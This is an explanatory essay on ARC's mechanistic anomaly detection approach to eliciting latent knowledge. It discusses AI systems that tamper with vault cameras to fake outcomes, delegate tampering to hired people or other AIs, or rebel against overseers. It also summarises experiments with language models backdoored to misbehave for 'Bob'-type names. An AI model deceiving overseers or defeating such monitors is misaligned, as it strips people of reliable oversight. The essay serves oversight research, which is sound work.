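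An explanation can include "the robber tampers, so the camera looks right" and "the robber tampers, so the plate looks right", but omit the link from tampering to the agreement between camera and plate. It explains the trusted set almost as well without that link. When the robber tampers, the explanation accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, so the detector flags the plan.

The trusted set also has to include days when the diamond is plainly absent. If the diamond were always there, Var(S) in the formula would be zero, and there would be almost no agreement to explain.

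ARC suggested a toy world for testing whether a detector can separate these cases. A robot moves around a grid with walls, rocks of different weights and colours, and a diamond on a pressure plate. Two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them. After 200 steps a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The robot can trap the robber, or it can put diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and something of the right weight on the plate. ARC expected a reporter to learn the difference easily in a world this simple, but thought solving the problem with anomaly detection would be much less trivial.

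The two-sensor repair may not work at all. It requires judging how well an explanation captures the sensors' agreement on a single input, but that agreement is measured by a covariance, which is an average over many inputs. ARC thinks this idea makes sense for one simple kind of explanation, which tracks averages and correlations through the network layer by layer, but does not know how far it extends beyond that.

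### An unusual start and an unusual journey

The repair works best for events that happen before the histories meet. A glider gun acts before the glider reaches sensor A, so in principle the detector can ignore it. It is less clear how well the repair handles interference that happens between the two sensors.

ARC considers a glider that passes A, hits debris and begins to fall apart, then hits a second piece that happens to repair it. It reaches B on time. ARC expects the detector to reject this one, unless such accidents were common in training. ARC hopes the detector would accept a glider that gets through only because a machine clears the debris ahead of it, but says this depends on exactly how the scientists specify a glider.

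The nanobot battle is more like the repaired glider than the glider gun, because the diamond was in the vault, something grabbed it, and it fell back into place. An explanation that includes why the diamond normally stays in place fails here. But the detector needs that step to reject a thief's atom-for-atom replica. Without it, the detector may accept the replica as well as the rescued diamond.

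ARC's strawberry cases show the same tension. ARC wants a strawberry picked by a robot to count as real, even if robots have never picked strawberries before, and admits that this depends on the two-sensor repair. If the robot smashes the strawberry on the way and then carefully rebuilds it, ARC expects the detector to reject it. Ideally, ARC says, the rebuilt strawberry would count as real only if the smashed one did, and people would decide whether the smashed one did. An owner would surely accept a diamond that had been out of place for a moment, but nothing in the method ensures that the detector would accept it too.

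ARC put the two-sensor idea mostly on hold in 2022 until it knew more about explanations, and had not taken the idea much further by 2026. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that he still believes explanations will let developers define training objectives in terms of what causes people's observations. He adds that ARC has not spent much time on this recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck.

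### Half-finished tampering

ARC had changed its proposal for telling harmless novelty from tampering by the time Matolcsi left. The newer version relies on the contradictions between sensor readings that arise when someone tampers with only some of the sensors. Matolcsi thinks this version probably grew out of the two-sensor idea.

The predictor takes a starting situation and a list of proposed actions, perhaps in a form that people cannot read. The test removes some of the actions and checks what the predictor then expects the cameras to show. Suppose a thief is coming and can get in through the door or the vent. One plan closes both, and the other sends fake footage to two cameras:

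| Actions left in the plan | Close the door and the vent | Fake camera 1 and camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both cameras show the diamond | Both cameras show the diamond |
| First only | Both show an empty pedestal | Only camera 1 shows the diamond |
| Second only | Both show an empty pedestal | Only camera 2 shows the diamond |
| Neither | Both show an empty pedestal | Both show an empty pedestal |

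An incomplete defence can lose the diamond, but all the cameras still show that it is gone, whereas incomplete tampering produces conflicting footage. The operator rejects a plan if *any* selection of its actions leads to such a conflict.

This test handles novelty better than a comparison with the trusted set. If the AI builds only half of its nanobots, the robber's swarm may steal the diamond, but then all the cameras will show an empty pedestal. The plan passes the test even though nothing like it happened in training. People can also recognise a contradiction by looking at the footage, without having to find the concept of a diamond inside the predictor.

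Matolcsi calls the idea clever but has four doubts about it. One is that nobody knows how to do it properly. If the actions were in English, one could delete half the sentences. When the list is unreadable, one can still make crude deletions and look for contradictions, or add noise to the AI's internal activity to see whether it reveals what it is hiding. Matolcsi supports such experiments but does not see why they need ARC's explanations. The test felt to him like something ARC added after realising that the original method fails on unfamiliar events.

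He is less worried about the number of combinations. A plan with 30 actions has 2³⁰ possible selections, more than a billion, but he expects an efficient search could get around this. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a plan fakes ten cameras with ten separate actions, and the test keeps each action with probability one half. A contradiction appears unless the test keeps all ten or none, so a single random selection exposes the plan with probability 1 − 2/1,024, or about 99.8%.

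That calculation assumes the tampering comes in separate pieces, but a plan that takes over the one computer behind all the cameras has no such half-finished version.

### Hired tamperers

The same weakness appears when the AI hires people or builds a second AI to do the tampering. If the test removes that action, no tampering happens. If the test leaves it in, the helpers do all the tampering. The camera feeds match in both cases, so Matolcsi expects the test to miss the plan.

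ARC's answer, as Matolcsi understood it, is to delete parts of the *explanation* instead of parts of the plan. The explanation of why the footage looks good would include "the hired people will tamper with camera 1" and "the hired people will tamper with camera 2", and deleting either one would make the cameras disagree. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An explanation of an honest defence also relies on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he does not know whether the predicted footage would stay coherent if that fact were deleted. He allows that he may have misunderstood the proposal. The method also requires the explanation to include details of what the hired people do. If it contains only "they will do what the AI wants", that covers every camera at once, so there is nothing to delete separately.

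In 2022, ARC had discussed the possibility that an AI would delegate tampering to others. It suggested closely supervising the AI's actions for signs that it is creating or recruiting such agents, and asking friendly AI systems to help defend the sensors. Christiano also argued against rejecting a method too early because of these cases. If the second AI has to tamper deliberately, a method that recognises deliberate tampering by the first may also work on the second. He agreed that ARC would eventually have to address these cases, after solving the ones without outside agents.

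Christiano's 2026 reply to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is more modest. Matolcsi had warned against relying on goal-based explanations when the vault's AI builds another AI. Christiano agrees, noting that the first AI may not know whether the new one is aligned. ARC does not promise that an aligned AI will build only aligned successors, but it hopes to give automated researchers the same alignment techniques it gives human ones.

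Supervision and detection together partly answer the objection about hired tamperers. The operator can reject any plan that visibly hires people or builds an AI. If she cannot read the plan, she needs another way to learn whether it does either, which a truthful reporter would have provided.

### Robbers who also tamper

The remaining objection is that the test can reject a good plan from an honest AI. A robber wants to take the diamond and fake the footage to hide the theft. The AI protects the diamond and stops him from reaching the cameras. If the test removes half of the AI's actions, half of the cameras lose their protection and the robber fakes their footage. That footage now conflicts with the footage from the other cameras, so the operator rejects the plan, even though the AI did what she wanted.

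Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no proposed solution. He considers it fairly serious, but less worrying than the proposal's other problems. It matters for a vault because a competent robber would want to tamper with the cameras.

Removing the robber's actions as well, to see whether the contradiction depends on him, would require finding the part of the predictor that represents him, because his actions are not on the AI's list and exist only in the predictor's forecast.

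## Whether human concepts return in the choice of what is normal

To leave the robber out of the forecast, someone would first have to find the part of the predictor that represents him, which again requires translation. People also make several decisions before a detector can run. They choose which pattern in the footage it should monitor and certify a set of cases as ordinary. They, or the algorithm they write, must also decide where one mechanism ends and another begins, which departures matter, and how abstractly to describe the usual reason for the pattern. If any of these decisions requires knowing which part of the predictor represents the diamond, the method still depends on translation.

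### What the camera has to show

"A diamond is visible on the pedestal" is a human concept, but it describes the footage, so nobody has to look for it inside the predictor. Developers trained the predictor to forecast camera images, which people can look at however strange the computation behind them. Someone can label a few thousand images using only what they show, train a classifier on the labels, and use the classifier's score as f.

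ARC proposes a small test problem that shows how this works. A model turns a string of 10,000 bits into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Some bits make it draw lines, and others make it draw squares or circles or switch on single pixels. A second model learns to detect a square near the centre. It usually detects one because the bits encode a square, but occasionally because four unrelated lines happen to form one. The task is to separate the two cases automatically, using what the two models compute.

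People supply the word "square" here, but they apply it only to pixels and don't have to say which bits mean "draw a square". Four lines that happen to meet in the right places also form a square by any ordinary definition. The detector would separate these accidental squares from deliberate ones, a distinction that the human definition doesn't make. A human concept therefore selects the pattern, but the structure of the model determines which causes of that pattern count as different.

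This only works for outputs that people can read. In its toy worlds, such as the grid with a robot and a robber, ARC expects the model will need extra training targets, for example the full state of the grid, to learn how its world works. ARC assumes these targets are in a form people cannot understand, since otherwise people could define a good outcome in terms of the full state. So the monitored pattern has to come from the few sensors that people can interpret.

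They can still make the pattern more specific. ARC's Game of Life scientists might notice that A-B patterns are more common when there are fewer live cells around the sensors, and ask for an explanation of that as well. For a strawberry, the pattern includes the shape, the red colour, the green stem, the seeds and the flavour. Each addition is a fact about appearances, and leaves fewer other mechanisms that could produce the whole pattern. The method can't be used for something that doesn't affect appearances. If a patient's pain affects none of the sensors, there is no pattern that is usually caused by her feeling well.

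### Who certifies the ordinary cases

The trusted set requires more of people, because they have to certify that a diamond was actually there whenever the camera showed one. Doing this correctly takes an ordinary understanding of diamonds and some care, but no knowledge of the predictor. But people want a detector because some fakes are too good for them to notice, and such a fake may already be in the set.

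In the interview with Filan, Xu asked how one knows that the clean set is clean, and said he did not quite know. One idea he offered was to start with a policy whose weights are still random. Its actions are incoherent, so it cannot hack all the sensors, and if a diamond appears on camera, the policy has not faked it. Developers could then ask whether diamonds appear for the same reason under a more sophisticated policy.

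With this approach, nobody has to recognise tampering by the AI if the AI was incapable of it. But a robber could still tamper, and a random policy will hardly ever stop a theft, so its footage contains almost no successful defences. More capable policies would add some, but they are also more capable of cheating. In a footnote to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi doubts that a training set can be both diverse enough and free of misbehaviour by the AI.

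A large sample helps only if people can recognise tampering. If they check n independent cases and find no tampering, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, since (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is roughly e⁻³, or 5%. To support the one-in-a-million allowance in ARC's strawberry example, they would need about three million clean cases. If their checks catch only half of all tampering, they would need six million. If one kind of tampering passes every check, they can't learn how common it is by checking more cases.

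The best reply is that developers can choose easy cases. They can lock the vault, post guards they trust, and test the diamond by hand the next morning. A reporter's training data also has to come from cases like these, so the detector requires no more certainty than translation would. Some of Christiano and colleagues' practical advice for training reporters also applies to detectors. They recommend using a small amount of data prepared with extreme care, getting labels from people who are likely to make different mistakes, and withholding some data from the predictor so that it cannot reliably infer what the evaluators can detect. They would also train many different reporters and treat an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. Developers could combine detectors in the same way, though this would produce more false alarms.

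People also can't finish certification once and for all. Xu gives Filan the example of adding a sixth camera to a system with five. By default, what counts as a living person depends only on the first five, and the AI ignores the sixth when it chooses actions. To include it, people have to provide a new clean set in which the humans are alive according to all six cameras. They could use the old cameras to check this, as long as they didn't replace everything at once.

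Xu gave this example after Filan asked about an AI that improves the people watching the cameras, by keeping them healthy or helping them concentrate. That could change how well their judgments agree, and the detector might flag it, though Xu was not sure. His fallback was to have people design all improvements to the sensors and have the AI only protect them. This keeps the decision with people who understand their instruments, but it gives up some of the help they might have wanted from the AI.

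### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

Even a perfectly clean set specifies only which *cases* are normal. The detector still has to divide the computation into mechanisms, and the trick with cell 33004 shows why that division must be restricted. If we may split the explanation by any fact that is true of the new input but rare in training, we can drop the part that covers this input.

Such a fact is always available. A starting grid of 100 by 100 cells with 10% alive has about 1,000 live cells, and about 41 billion ways to choose four of them. The chance that any particular four are all alive in another random grid is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. If the chosen four lie well away from the glider's path, an explanation that applies only when they are not all alive excludes about 0.01% of the gliders in training, which is well within a 99.9% threshold. It also excludes the glider in front of the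 scientists.

As ARC points out, ordinary logic lets us prove that a pattern is common by proving that some condition X is common and that X implies the pattern, even if the second proof never uses X. A person would object that the four cells have nothing to do with the glider. The question is whether an algorithm can establish that without the concept of a glider.

Both of ARC's restrictions on the form of explanations are meant to prevent this. The calculation that carries the glider from A to B never refers to the four cells, so it holds without any assumption about them, and no deletion can make it depend on them. ARC wants choosing a part to resemble picking terms from a sum, rather than training a classifier that can arbitrarily sort individual cases into good and bad.

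Both restrictions rely only on the structure of the reasoning, so if either works, this decision requires no translation. But the outcome still depends on how the network happens to be built. Suppose training produced one set of weights that tracks the diamond on most days and another that tracks it on 29 February. A correct explanation then has two terms, and the second uses the date. Leap days are one day in 1,461, or about 0.07%, so a detector with a threshold of 99.9% can drop the second term and will then flag every plan on a leap day. A person who knew that both sets of weights track the diamond would merge them, but knowing that requires the mapping between the predictor's parts and human concepts that the detector was meant to avoid.

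An estimate that Xu gives Filan also depends on how finely the explanation separates mechanisms. He considers a simple procedure that whitelists every mechanism seen in training and flags all others. If new cases come from the same distribution as a million clean samples, he expects a false alarm rate of around one in a million, because any mechanism much more common than that would already have appeared. That is right for one mechanism. But suppose there are 100,000 harmless mechanisms, each with a probability of one in a million. Each has a 37% chance of not appearing in the samples, so the missing ones would together cause false alarms in about 3.7% of new cases (100,000 × 0.000001 × 0.37).

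Xu would have people inspect the flagged cases and add the harmless ones to the whitelist. They don't need to understand the mechanism as long as they can find out what happened by examining the vault. This approach stops working when the only evidence is the predictor's computation.

### Strawberries that the detector would refuse

Two mechanisms can be clearly different even if nobody cares which one was at work. ARC explores this with the problem of getting a very smart AI to put a strawberry on a plate, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, uses to discuss alignment. ARC wants to be able to tell whether a plan would deliver a real strawberry, even if the plan involves a military campaign to defend a convoy carrying the last one in existence, and even if an equally complicated plan could deliver a fake that no person would ever notice. In Yudkowsky's more recent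 version, the AI must provide two strawberries that are identical down to their cells but not their molecules. ARC thinks its approach could handle that version too, but finds it more complicated and less interesting.

ARC imagines an AI with a probability distribution over the world's starting state and a detailed physical model of what happens next. The pattern to explain is that the appearance, smell, taste and other features of strawberries tend to occur together. One explanation is that the starting state already contains strawberries, for example in supermarkets, and that objects usually keep their properties. Another is that the starting state contains seeds with the right combination of genes, which grow into plants that bear strawberries. The detector accepts an object only if every explanation that covers at least 99.9999% of the pattern also covers that object.

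| Object on the plate | What works as usual | What is unusual | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory imitation that looks and tastes right | The senses and cameras | Someone designed it to give these impressions | Not a strawberry |
| An atom-for-atom replica | Its physical properties produce the impressions | A copying machine brought the properties together | Not a strawberry |
| A berry from a plant grown from a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome | The genes produce the properties | Sequencing and synthesis brought the genes together | Not a strawberry |
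| A berry that a robot picked in a field | The genes, the growth and the fruit | The picker | A strawberry, if the two-sensor repair works |

The atomic replica fails because its properties occur together only as a result of the machine copying all of them, when it could have copied just some. The berry from the synthesised genome grows in the normal way, so the explanation fails one step earlier, where it has to account for the combination of genes. Almost everyone outside this discussion would call that berry a strawberry. The detector therefore picks out something narrower than the human concept, because it also requires a particular kind of history.

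ARC's post says that rejecting the replica looked like a bug at first but is exactly the right behaviour. By analogy, an AI asked to move a person from one place to another should not kill her and assemble a perfect copy at the destination, even if it represents her as atoms that constantly change and have no fixed identity. ARC therefore stops looking in the model for "a particular configuration of atoms that behaves like a strawberry" and looks instead for whatever gives rise to that pattern. This could be strawberries that the model treats as basic objects, or their shared evolutionary history, and a perfect atomic copy preserves neither.

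This is persuasive for people, because most of us care whether someone survives a journey, but less persuasive for fruit. The same rule gives both verdicts, and one feels right because of our values, which are not part of the rule. Diamonds fall in between. A laboratory-grown diamond has the same crystal structure as a mined one, so a manufacturer of drills might accept a swap that a collector would call theft. A detector trained only on mined diamonds would flag the swap, in agreement with the collector.

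The drill manufacturer can correct this by adding laboratory-grown diamonds to the trusted set. She specifies what matters to her through examples, so she doesn't have to find "diamond" in the predictor. But she has to anticipate the difference and obtain clean examples of it, which is hard if the AI invents a new way to make diamonds.

Someone also has to decide how much of an object's history should count. Christiano and colleagues discuss an AI that makes a strawberry from scratch, and admit that it may be unclear whether the result is a strawberry. They propose to resolve this by repeatedly asking why. An ordinary strawberry is a strawberry because it came from a strawberry plant, and the plant has its properties because it grew from the seed of an earlier plant. The ambiguity ends when this chain reaches a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange.

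That gives the method a reference point that needs no translation, since people can name a date without knowing how the AI represents plants. Over time, however, fewer things will have a history untouched by AI. If AI systems spend twenty years breeding crops, perhaps no strawberry on sale will descend from older plants in the usual way. People would then have to decide which changes were harmless.

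Caution often has little downside. Someone who wants a strawberry loses nothing if the AI has to fetch one from a field instead of growing one from synthetic DNA. So it is reasonable to use a rule stricter than the human concept, at least until the AI has to do something new and good.

### When betrayal and good behaviour have the same reason

Even when people agree on a history, they can describe it at several levels of detail. ARC contrasts two explanations of why a predictor's forecasts show diamonds staying in place. The *teleological* explanation is that developers trained the model to match reality, and real diamonds stay in place. The *mechanistic* explanation refers only to the model's weights and inputs.

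The teleological explanation is that the model matches what the camera shows because developers trained it to. This doesn't help a detector, because it is just as true when someone has hacked the camera. ARC sets this kind of explanation aside by arguing that the weights "screen off" the training process. Once the weights are fixed, it should be possible to explain what the model does without mentioning how training produced them.

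This excludes the developers' purposes but not any that the model has acquired. If a model pursues a goal, its weights implement that pursuit, and a mechanistic explanation may describe it. Filan raised this point with the example of a person learning chess, who has to think about tempo and position for the first time but at a very high level still reasons as she always has. A description general enough to count her chess thinking as her usual reasoning would also cover an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over.

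Xu called this an "extremely valid" objection and added his own example. If a meteor is heading for Earth, people want the AI to do something drastic to deflect it. But the AI might also see that everyone is distracted and use the opportunity to rebel. Both responses are unprecedented, and the AI could be using the same general ability to plan in both.

Xu replied that the detector should be applied only to why a plan's forecast looks good, not to how the AI thought of the plan. Filan had raised the chess example against Xu's earlier suggestion that learned systems often deal with new events without changing how they work. Xu had imagined an AI journalist covering the first coup attempt it has ever seen. It describes what the cameras show and sends the report to the newspaper, as on any other day, and Xu hopes that a detector would not flag this. If it starts inventing events, or hides the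 coup because of some allegiance, it has switched to a different kind of reasoning and the detector should flag it.

The example is easy to accept because Xu has already described the journalist at a useful level of generality. "It reports what it sees" covers an unexpected coup but excludes a cover-up. A detector working on an unlabelled computation would have to find that level on its own.

ARC mentions a stranger model for which the explanation's level of detail matters just as much. A predictor tries to forecast the world honestly but thinks it may be in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence predictors like it. It forecasts sensibly in ordinary conditions, but at a few key moments it concludes that the simulators are likely to introduce an error, and it forecasts that error. ARC expects this to be a mechanistic anomaly for the same reasons as deception. But the model has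 been predicting what it will observe next all along. Only a more detailed explanation, which includes the fact that the model's ideas about simulators never affected a forecast in training, would stop applying at the key moments.

Matolcsi's doubt about deceptive models is that a betrayal may serve the model's usual goal, and this doubt is also about the level of description. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he accepts that there may be a way to draw the line between normal and anomalous that catches the betrayal without too many false alarms, but says he never really understood why ARC believes there has to be one.

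Xu's approach to the day-50 example avoids translation because it treats all constants alike, whether they concern the calendar year or a decision to be honest. Someone could reduce the false alarms by sorting the constants into those that matter and those that don't, but she would need to know what they stood for.

### Letting a slow model define normal

All these choices are unnecessary if something else already defines the right answer. This is the appeal of *safe distillation*, Matolcsi's name for the easier problem that ARC often studied. A slow, trusted model T defines the right answer, and an anomaly is any case where a fast, untrusted model U gives a different one. T uses long chains of thought, while the detector has only about as much time as U takes to run.

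In safe distillation, anyone who doubts a verdict can in principle settle the matter by running T and comparing. The task also looks possible in theory, because U can solve the same problems as T and so should contain the information needed to predict T's answer, even when U gives a different one. Matolcsi understood ARC to think it must be able to do safe distillation before it can solve the general problem.

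People still have to decide whether to trust T, but they can base that decision on what T does when they have time to check it. T must also be able to handle the case in question. If the robber brings a device that T cannot reason about, T's answer is no longer a good standard for what U should do.

Matolcsi's doubts are about how a detector could use T. At ARC, he vaguely pictured looking for parts of U and T that play equivalent roles, to find the parts of U that reveal what T would output. This search for correspondences between two systems with different internal representations resembles ontology identification, with T in place of the human.

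He considers it hopeless in the chess example and not much better in realistic ones. U might produce its answer in a single pass through the network while T writes out a long argument, and it is unclear how to match steps of the argument to anything in that pass. The problem is harder if the models can use tools, search the web or consult people. They may then agree partly because of what is on the web, so an explanation of their agreement has to include facts about the web as well as the weights.

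He concludes that even a reliable T would leave researchers with little to do except solve the general problem, in which the detector learns from examples and has no exact definition of an anomaly. As he recalls, most of ARC's theoretical work at the time assumed a slow but reliable catastrophe detector. Safe distillation is a special case of that assumption, because when only one answer is safe, the catastrophe detector can run T and check whether U agrees. If he is right, much of that work made little progress on the general problem. His objection does not affect the definition, though, because with T, people can say exactly what counts as an anomaly without translating U's concepts, even if a fast detector turns out to need some of that translation.

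### Where knowledge of human values would have to come from

T could answer questions in unfamiliar situations because people trusted it to. A translator trained on easy cases would have to extend human concepts to those situations by itself. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, a short forum post based on conversations with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Adam Shimi, argues that it could not extend them very far.

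One aim of ELK, according to the post, is to avoid teaching an AI human values. Developers collect answers to objective questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and leave out questions such as whether to go ahead with a plan. The AI learns human concepts from these answers, and people apply their own values to what it reports. But when a situation is strange enough, people revise their concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they value. The training data leaves out those values by design, so an AI could learn today's concepts perfectly and still not know how people would extend them.

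Suppose a surgical procedure turns a patient into her own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works and she looks well, but she will starve because her enzymes no longer fit most ordinary food. The same procedure would not harm a diamond's owner, since the crystal is identical to its mirror image. Moving or rotating the patient or the diamond is also harmless. A translator given examples of healthy patients in many positions has to extend "healthy" to rotated patients but not to mirrored ones. Someone would notice the problem only if they thought to ask whether she will be able to eat.

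A more precise version of the argument requires two things of an automatic translator. It must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when unsure. It must also correctly answer "yes" in at least one case that people could not label. Developers can then add its new answers to the training data, train another translator, and repeat. If every round succeeds, the process ends only when it has covered every case, including those in which people would have had to revise their concepts. So either the translator somehow learned human values from unrelated questions, or it stopped at the right point. Stopping at the right point also seems to require human values, since people have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their purposes.

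The repetition is the weakest part of this. Retraining on a translator's own answers adds no evidence about the world, so any new knowledge must come from the original data or from the assumption that each round succeeds. That assumption is very strong. If each round independently had a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance of getting through 5,000 rounds without an error would be under 1%. The process might also stop early, once it has covered all the cases ELK is mainly about, which have clear answers but which people could not label themselves.

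Another reply is that a translator does not need an answer for everything. It could output "ambiguous" for a diamond that someone has taken apart and put back together, and the planner could choose a plan with a clear "yes" instead. This would be enough for the vault if the translator could detect ambiguity. That is difficult because an ambiguous case can seem clear, as the mirrored patient's good health does to an overseer who has never heard of mirror-image molecules.

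Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave part of this problem aside. They describe *model splintering*, the problem of carrying a goal over from one model of the world to another, as the "other half" of ontology identification. The task in that half is to extend a partial translation that already handles the narrow questions. They think people can postpone it if AI keeps them safe in the meantime. An answer in *how is arc planning to use elk* likewise treats ELK as a component of getting good human feedback. Values then come from the people who give the feedback, and they should decide when and how AI takes part in moral deliberation. Every proposal the respondent had seen for AI to replace that deliberation seemed really bad to them.

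An anomaly detector decides when to stop in a different way, because it counts a case as normal only if the usual mechanism still explains it. It would probably flag the mirrored patient, without being taught about digestion, for the same reason it would flag an atomic replica. The procedure rebuilt her, so the usual account of why a body keeps its properties no longer applies. The detector would also flag the mirrored diamond, although no owner would mind, because it has no information about which of the two changes matters to people.

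After mirrored diamonds and mirrored patients are flagged, people can add the diamonds to the trusted set and keep the patients out. Their values then enter through a human decision, as ARC wants. But to decide well, they need to know that a mirrored patient will starve, and the flag shows only that something about her is unusual.

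## What experiments on language models show about doing without translation

To test whether a detector flags the right inputs, researchers have trained language models to misbehave in known ways. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob.

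### Alice and Bob

The models answer questions with two possible answers, drawn from 12 datasets. In the addition set, a model judges claims such as "23 + 45 = 68". Alice accepts this claim, while Bob accepts "23 + 45 = 78" because his rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum. In another set, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and Bob bases his answer on whether the second contains a word such as "not". His rules sometimes give the right answer, so he and Alice agree on some questions.

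Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately. They called the easiest quarter of each dataset easy and the hardest quarter hard. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on each layer of the model. A probe is a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the layer's activations and estimates whether the claim is true.
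2. For each question, put the outputs of all the probes into one list, x.
3. Fit a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the lists for Alice's easy questions. This gives a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each probe's output varies and how the outputs vary together.
4. Score each new question by its *Mahalanobis distance* from the mean, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a list of probe outputs is, given how those outputs normally vary. Suppose there are only two probes, and their outputs have a correlation of 0.9. If both outputs are one standard deviation above their means, the distance is about 1.0. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, the distance is about 4.5, because the two outputs normally rise and fall together. This may be part of why the detector works, since in Bob's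 contexts, probes on the middle layers tend to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes follow what the model is about to say.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a random hard question for Bob gets a higher anomaly score than a random hard question for Alice. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average AUROC over datasets ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

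They also used the probes as simple reporters, training them on Alice's easy questions and reading off answers to Bob's hard ones. The best type reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for one with correct labels in Alice's contexts. The detector's 0.95 and the probe's 0.79 don't show that detection beats translation, because the probe has to separate true claims from false ones, while the detector has to separate Bob's questions from Alice's, including those on which Bob is right. The probe's result is also encouraging for translation, because a linear readout recovered much of what these models knew, even on questions harder than any it had trained on.

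### Which labels the detector needed

If the probes learned from truth labels, people gave the detector a human concept after all. Mallen and colleagues trained most of their probes on Alice's labels, which are the correct answers. In a later update, EleutherAI describes the probes as predicting the model's output on Alice's easy questions. The labels are nearly the same either way, since the model has learned to answer those questions correctly. But developers can record a model's output without understanding the question, whereas labelling the correct answer requires somebody who knows it. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their training could count as a search for either the correct answer or the model's output.

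Two of the seven probe types avoid the issue because they learn their directions without truth labels. One, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations along which a claim and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. The other uses the direction along which claims and their negations differ most. Detectors built on these probes averaged 0.90 and 0.91, slightly below the 0.92 to 0.95 for detectors built on supervised probes. Both probes use some labels to decide which end of the direction means "true", but reversing or rescaling a probe's output leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, so these labels don't affect the detector.

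Truth labels therefore contributed little to the result. People still framed every item as a claim with a true and a false answer, which gave the probes a contrast to detect. The vault's predictor forecasts video, and nothing in its training would divide its internal states into claims and negations.

### Sixteen Alices and sixteen Bobs

In the original test, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could do well by detecting which name appeared. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, David Johnston and two colleagues (2025) replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The detector's trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve others of each kind. This made detection harder on most datasets, and often much harder.

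They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many combinations of features and scoring rules. The main features were:

- **Activations:** the model's internal state at a given layer.
- **Attribution:** an estimate of how much the final answer would change if one replaced the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between words) with, for example, its average.
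- **Probe shift:** an estimate of how far such replacements would reduce the accuracy of a probe that predicts the model's output.
- **Sparse autoencoder features:** the activations broken down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

The simplest scoring rule was again the Mahalanobis distance. The local outlier factor, another rule, compares how isolated a new point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. One rule for the autoencoder counted how many of a new input's active features had never been active on the trusted set.

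These are "online" rules, which judge each input without having seen other test data. "Offline" rules can also use a large unlabelled collection of test inputs. The best offline rule averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, while the best online rules averaged 0.852 and 0.762. The online figures matter more for the vault, because even the first theft has to be caught before it succeeds.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives, to two decimal places, the mean over detectors and the score of whichever detector did best on that task:

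| Task | Mistral, mean | Llama, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
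| Inference between sentences | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some of the failures are weak evidence against the detectors, because on the test questions for hemisphere, inference and science, Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was no anomaly to find. But it had learned to do so for population and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly. The science set is also flawed because over 99% of the easy claims are true and over 99% of the hard ones are false, so normal test questions already look very different from the trusted set.

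Some successes are also hard to interpret. Mistral barely changed its behaviour for Bob in modular addition, but detectors still scored well on that task. This suggests that they picked up on something other than a change in how the model worked out its answer, quite possibly the kind of name.

The "best" columns also overstate what a developer could achieve, because she would have to choose a detector before knowing which inputs were anomalous. That choice is difficult because the ranking changes between studies. Mahalanobis distance on activations was the best online method for Mistral in EleutherAI's update, at 0.87, but in the 2025 paper it scored 0.816, behind five others.

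### Same answer, different reason

Johnston and colleagues reported separate figures for questions on which Alice and Bob agree. A mechanistic detector should flag Bob on these questions even though his answer is correct. The local outlier factor on Mistral's activations scored 0.841 on them, slightly above the 0.807 it scored on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. So the detectors do not depend on wrong answers. They may be detecting Bob's faulty rule, or only the model's representation of who is speaking.

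None of these methods uses an explanation in ARC's sense. A Gaussian fitted to activations shows that the model is in an unusual state, but the cause could have nothing to do with the answer. Attribution comes closer to ARC's question because it estimates which parts of the model affect the answer. Even so, it only roughly matched activations on Mistral and did worse on Llama. It sometimes scored modestly above chance where activations failed completely, but simply combining the two brought no improvement.

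The other methods mostly made the same distinctions. Across datasets and layers, Mahalanobis distance scores on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with local outlier factor scores on activations and 0.99 with the count of new autoencoder features. The correlation between scores from activations and scores from attribution was lower, at 0.60. Running several detectors at once therefore gives less protection than one would expect from their number.

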